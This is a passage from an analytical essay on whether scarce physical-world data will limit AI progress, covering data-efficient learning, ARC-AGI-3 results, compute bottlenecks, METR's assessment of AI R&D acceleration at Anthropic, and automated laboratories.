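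Patel's limit also assumes that the company starts with the best split. Many companies train a small model on far more data than the best split would use, because a small model is cheaper to run. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an infinitely large model could match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens while using only about 90 billion tokens, about 170 times less data. This partly supports the critics' point about the small computers in cars. But 90 billion tokens is still 450 times what a person hears and reads.

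Some of Patel's readers object to using the prediction penalty as a measure at all. Language models are already much better than people at guessing the next token, which is what the penalty measures. A small reduction in the penalty might also produce a large improvement in some useful skill, such as learning from a prompt.

The most important limitation is that the calculation changes only the size of the model. A new way of learning could change a and b. If it raised b from 0.366 to 0.5 and left B unchanged, about 5 billion tokens would reduce the data term to the value that now takes 20 trillion, nearly 4,000 times fewer. B would probably change too, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows that Patel's figure of about ten limits the data saved by making today's models bigger, not the data a different method could save.

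### Getting more from the same data

Companies had little reason to look for such a method while new text was easy to get. Researchers have recently begun to study what happens when data is scarce and computing is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about Patel's figure for a person.

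With ordinary training, a model that was trained on the same text too many times or had too many parameters began to memorise it and got worse on new text. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero unless the data counteract it. The best strength for their largest models was about 30 times the usual level. They then trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They estimate that ordinary training, even with unlimited computing, would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods.

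The company could afterwards run one small network instead of the whole group, since a single small network trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the improvement. The data savings were larger when Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one with 73 billion.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) applies the same network layers several times to each input, which adds computation without adding parameters. This helped with training sets of 10 to 100 million words, where ordinary transformers often got worse as they grew. The slowrun benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), also limits training data, to 100 million tokens, but allows almost unlimited computing.

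These improvements are small compared with the gap. Closing a 100,000-fold difference would take seven improvements as large as the 5.17-fold one, each multiplying the gains from those before it.

Game-playing systems have made larger gains by learning a model of the game and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2 had about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games and beat the human reference score in 15. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find, it scored about 100 points, compared with a person's 70,000. Davidson considers methods like EfficientZero V2's one promising way to make learners more efficient.

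### Does a learning method carry over?

Davidson argues that a learning algorithm that needed very little data to master programming would probably work for physical jobs too, because learning algorithms carry over to new fields far better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, but a network trained only on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for language and now also processes images and sound and controls robots. People can learn string theory even though human learning evolved on the savannah.

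The transformer shows that one design can be useful in many fields, but it does not show that the design can learn from little data. Developers had to collect a new dataset for each field, and there is still too little data for training robots, even though they use the same basic design as chatbots. Davidson's argument depends on both the usefulness and the low data requirement carrying over to new fields.

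That is harder because a learner often needs less data when it relies on assumptions about its subject. An image network can be built on the assumption that an apple looks the same wherever it appears. It can then learn from an apple in one of 1,024 possible positions and recognise it in the rest. The same assumption would be a mistake in a spreadsheet, where moving a number to another column changes its meaning. The transformer makes few such assumptions, which may be part of the reason it spread so widely and is also a reason it needs so much data. The examples are selective too, since people remember the methods that spread and forget those that worked in only one field.

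People are Davidson's best evidence that a learner can be both general and efficient. But human learning developed in the physical world and later turned out to work for abstract subjects. His plan depends on a method developed on abstract subjects carrying over to physical tasks.

Davidson's answer is to test for transfer during development. A company could design a learner using programming and mathematics problems, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. It would also try the learner on a few physical tasks and keep changing the method until it worked on all of them. Davidson thinks this would give an AI company a large advantage over evolution, which never tested its learners on subjects like string theory.

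Physical tests of an efficient learner need not take long. If it needs 100 attempts per task and each takes a minute, ten robot arms could test it on 50 tasks in just over eight hours. A learner that needs a million attempts would keep one arm busy for almost two years on a single task. Reed's objection is therefore strongest against a data centre with no access to robots, which isn't what Davidson proposes. The company would still need 50 tasks varied enough to represent the rest of the economy, and a way to reset the objects after every attempt.

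A trained network can also transfer more of what it has learned to a new task than Davidson's contrast suggests. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to predict patterns on a grid that followed simple hidden rules, then trained it on language. Starting with 160 million tokens of grid patterns prepared the network better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The network had apparently learned something about how to infer rules from examples, so training on the right problems might provide part of a better learning method.

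Another of Patel's readers shares his doubt that inefficient learners will invent an efficient one, and calls the plan circular. Inefficient learning would make the search more resource-intensive, but not impossible. AI systems don't have to learn like people to propose a thousand training methods and measure which one needs the least data.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a digital test, also called ARC-AGI-3, of whether a system can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. The paper says the test measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills by exploring. The system sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use a few controls, such as direction keys, clicks or an undo button. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the system what the objects are, what the controls do or how to complete a level.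 Later levels add new rules to the same basic ones.

The score compares the system with people playing the game for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system gets full credit for a level if it takes as many actions as the human baseline, slightly more credit if it takes fewer actions, and only partial credit if it takes more. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. Trying controls at random therefore scores poorly even if it eventually works.

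When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

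Other developers have also found that the harness has a large effect on scores. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1% inside NVIDIA's harness, although the two tests had different budgets. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that by October, well-designed harnesses were bringing scores on the public games close to the maximum. If a model can learn a game's rules but loses track of them, better software for storing notes can raise its score without new training data.

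These results are evidence that current systems don't always need huge numbers of examples to learn. After training, a leading model can work out some unfamiliar rules in roughly as many actions as a person. The score doesn't account for what the model or the person learned beforehand, or for how long the model spends thinking. The foundation designed the games to be unfamiliar, but companies can train models on similar ones. According to the 2026 paper, this kind of training had made earlier versions of the test less informative.

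Learning a game's rules isn't always the hardest part. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games about discovering rules, includes one that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't beat even after researchers gave it the rules. Its developers also rewrote the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to find out how much of their difficulty comes from seeing and reasoning about space. They couldn't copy the games exactly because some puzzles depend on spatial layout.

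### From coloured squares to apples

A system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 has shown several skills that a robot needs. It can choose an informative experiment, notice when its theory is wrong and use what it learned on the next level. Astra's score is therefore some evidence for Davidson's view that AI companies can improve these skills on digital tasks.

But the games remove much of what makes physical learning slow. Every square has an exact colour, and nothing changes until the system makes a move. Some games also let the player undo a move, whereas a robot that bruises an apple can't undo the damage. The robot has to choose a force from a continuous range, its sensors may miss the damage, and the ripeness of the fruit varies between attempts.

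This variation limits even a perfect learner. In a simple game, pressing a button once may be enough to find out what it does. But suppose a robot has to find out whether a certain grip bruises 10% of apples or 20%. If it records only whether each apple bruised, its best possible guess will still be wrong about 8% of the time after 100 apples, and getting that down to 2% takes about 200. A better learner could manage with fewer apples by measuring the size of each bruise or using what it already knows about fruit.

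## How much of AI research depends on the physical world

A researcher can compare two ways of training a language model entirely inside a data centre, by running both training programs on the same data and comparing the scores of the resulting networks. Her experiment depends on the physical world mainly through the chips it runs on, which people had to design, manufacture and supply with electricity.

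### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI systems could help build better AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and make more chips. The delay before an improvement takes effect is shortest for software and longest for chip production. The table gives rough figures for today's industry.

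| Loop | Physical results it needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Usually none | Hours for a small experiment, months to train a leading model |
| Chip technology | Measurements from test chips | Months |
| Chip production | Experience of building and running factories | Years |

Engineers can do much of the work of chip design on computers, because a simulator can check a circuit before anyone makes it. A new manufacturing process is different. Suppose a chip has an area of A square centimetres, and the process leaves an average of D defects on each square centimetre. If the defects land at random, the share of chips without any is

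$$e^{-AD}$$

For a chip of 6 square centimetres, cutting D from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this share from 55% to 74%. In an afternoon, an AI system might propose a hundred ways to do that. But measuring D reliably for a new process requires making wafers with it, and a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. The factory could test many proposals at once, but if each round depends on the results of the last, it can fit in only about four rounds a year.

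A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. A shortage of physical data could therefore hold back chips and factories while the software kept improving on the chips a company already had. How far the software could get depends on how much research a company can do with a fixed number of chips.

### More researchers, the same chips

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If AI systems supplied a thousand times as much research labour, they would have a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same machines.

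Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula. If L is research labour, from people or AI systems, and K is the computing available for experiments, research output is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,L^{p} + 0.5\,K^{p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number p describes how easily labour can replace computing. If p is −1 and L and K are both 1, output is also 1. If L rises to 1,000 and K stays the same, output becomes 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. Even unlimited labour couldn't more than double output, because the term for computing stays at 0.5.

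Other values of p give very different answers. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − p).

| σ | p | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0 (as a limit) | 32 | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Near 0 | Very negative | 1 | 1 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, from how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. The baseline model suggests that labour and computing are strong substitutes, which would let self-improvement accelerate without more chips. In the alternative model, σ is about 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more chips.

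The baseline model counts computing itself as an input, while the alternative adjusts for the growing size of experiments on leading models. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, and a company responds by using four times as much computing per researcher. In the baseline, the company has shifted strongly towards the cheaper input, so σ is ln 4/ln 2, or 2. Now suppose that a full-size experiment also needs four times as much computing as before. The price of one experiment has doubled, yet the company runs as many per researcher as it did before, so the same spending records give a σ of 0 in the alternative.

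Which model is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes can't. New methods made the first stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times as efficient for the largest ones. Researchers who test only on small models could miss an improvement that matters only at full size. But they may have found so many improvements for large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the size their chips allowed.

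Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on wages and computing are limited. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. I don't think the findings rule out a software intelligence explosion or show that one is likely.

People can become the limit in a similar way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI systems can do a share α of research tasks, L people do the rest, and σ now describes how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is below 1, even unlimited computing can't raise research capacity above

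$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks allows at most 4 times as much research as the people could do alone. Automating 90% allows up to 100 times as much, and 99% up to 10,000 times. So if AI systems could do everything except replace broken servers and approve large training runs, those jobs could still limit research, but the limit might be very high.

### What Anthropic and METR have measured

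Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

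Survey answers vary widely. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The workers estimated that they worked 3 times as fast, but saving time on unimportant tasks adds little value. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". By these ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

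None of this directly measures how fast the models are improving. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in an August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. It then gave METR 11 weeks to check, with access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 members of staff.

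In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

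The estimate depends on the choice of data and how it is analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also relies on Anthropic models that the public hasn't seen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published for a recent model.

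METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so extra chips don't explain the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of it, though this figure is very uncertain. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, a new source of data or one big discovery might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

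In its assessment, METR also saw no sign that a shortage of data, chips or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This counts against the idea that AI research is about to stall for lack of data from the physical world. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

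Outsiders also can't check it, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

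Anthropic has since changed its position on the threshold. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), this judgement rests on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this too.

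### Engineering and judgement

These benchmark scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on such narrow tasks is weak evidence that agents can do open-ended research, where part of the job is deciding what counts as a good result.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from two papers that hadn't yet been published. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. These cases show that an agent can write and run all the code for a project without producing acceptable research, but two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both models have newer successors.

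If the agents lack judgement, the missing data are more likely to come from AI companies' own offices than from robots or factories.

Agents may also improve some parts of a system much faster than others. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on a process that AI systems can optimise and half on one that they can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the computing needed from 100 units to 55, so the run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. However much the agents improve that process, the whole run can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and expect the largest gains where it is easy to check whether a change has worked.

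### Does the loop sustain itself?

Making two years of progress in one doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic also hires more people and uses more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would still accelerate if those inputs stopped growing. In their model it would if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times h \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here g<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort. Their ratio plays the same role as Davidson's r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, since efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. A model gains 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The remaining term, h, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The condition holds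 if h is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate h, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assumed that AI gave engineers little or no help at the start of this period. For the end, they used a survey from April 2026 in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

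$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop wasn't sustaining itself in this period. They also expect h to rise, and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

At 15% per point, 16 points would have to make research about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain, but with a model that is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company's total research effort also includes computing, so a twelvefold gain for each engineer could leave h well below the threshold.

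Everything in the calculation is rough. If tripling research effort only doubles efficiency, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.63 and h has to reach 24%. The answer could also change if much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text may help only once, but that AI systems could help design new environments for reinforcement learning.

### Sciences that have to wait for results

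In most other sciences, a researcher can't test an idea by running a program. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to work out how much this would hold back a very capable AI system in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He listed five things that limit how much extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals age no faster because a scientist is clever.
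- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, and a better theorist might only help them build the next accelerator sooner.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, even enormous computing power may extend a forecast only slightly.
- People impose constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, and may be slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how fast a signal can travel.

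Amodei still expected rapid progress, because intelligence can find ways around some of these limits over time. For example, scientists might design an experiment that uses cells to answer a question they used to study in animals. He guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's forecast depends more on AI systems choosing better experiments and running them in parallel than on how fast they think. Suppose a biologist spends 4 days planning an experiment and analysing the results, and 10 days waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut the total from 14 days to 10, so she would work only 1.4 times as fast. If it also chose experiments well enough that she needed a fifth as many, she would reach the answer 7 times as fast. Growing many batches at once would save more time, provided that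 she didn't need the results of one to design the next.

### Automated laboratories

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this in a project they reported in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots mix and measure liquids. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, a program checked that the robots could carry them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. The cost of the protein fell by about 40%, from $698 a gram, the best earlier result, to $422. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory's procedures.

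The task suited this method very well. The protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it a recipe has made, and a single plate holds hundreds of tiny reactions. This gave GPT-5 a physical verifier that was almost as convenient as running a program. Most experiments on living animals have no verifier this convenient. OpenAI had also tested the recipes on only one protein. Since 36,000 attempts would help any search method, the result doesn't show how much GPT-5's own ideas contributed.

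Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, wants to use laboratories to train models as well. It announced $300 million in funding in September 2025, and one of its aims is to find materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. Its founders argue that models have nearly exhausted the text on the internet, and that scientific papers leave out most failed experiments. An automated laboratory could record all its failures, and a model could learn from them through reinforcement learning. This applies Silver and Sutton's idea to chemistry. The announcement described plans and gave no count of experiments or discoveries.

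An earlier project shows how automated experiments can produce wrong data. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software planned the recipes, robots heated the powders, and another program identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024, other chemists examined the data and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought the program had often mistaken known compounds, whose atoms are arranged less regularly, for the new ones the researchers wanted. A model trained on those results would have learned the program's mistakes.

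### Slower effects, faster models

The limits Amodei describes apply mainly to what AI can do for the world, and they need not slow AI research. If a model designs a promising drug for Alzheimer's disease, patients may have to wait years for the results of a trial. The model's developer can train several new models in the meantime, since none of them depends on the trial's outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues divide a model's capabilities into "narrow" ones, which help it find better algorithms, and "broad" ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems' ability to improve AI could therefore accelerate while their usefulness to hospitals or farms grew slowly. In practice the two kinds overlap, because software and mathematics are also valuable outside AI companies. A narrow system might also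 discover how to learn from far less data, which could quickly make later models more useful everywhere.

The effects can still limit the research through money. AI companies need revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for chips. If hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, the companies may earn less and buy fewer chips. They also need places to put them. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth in three years. Whether having fewer chips also slows the software loop depends on σ, the number for which Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers.
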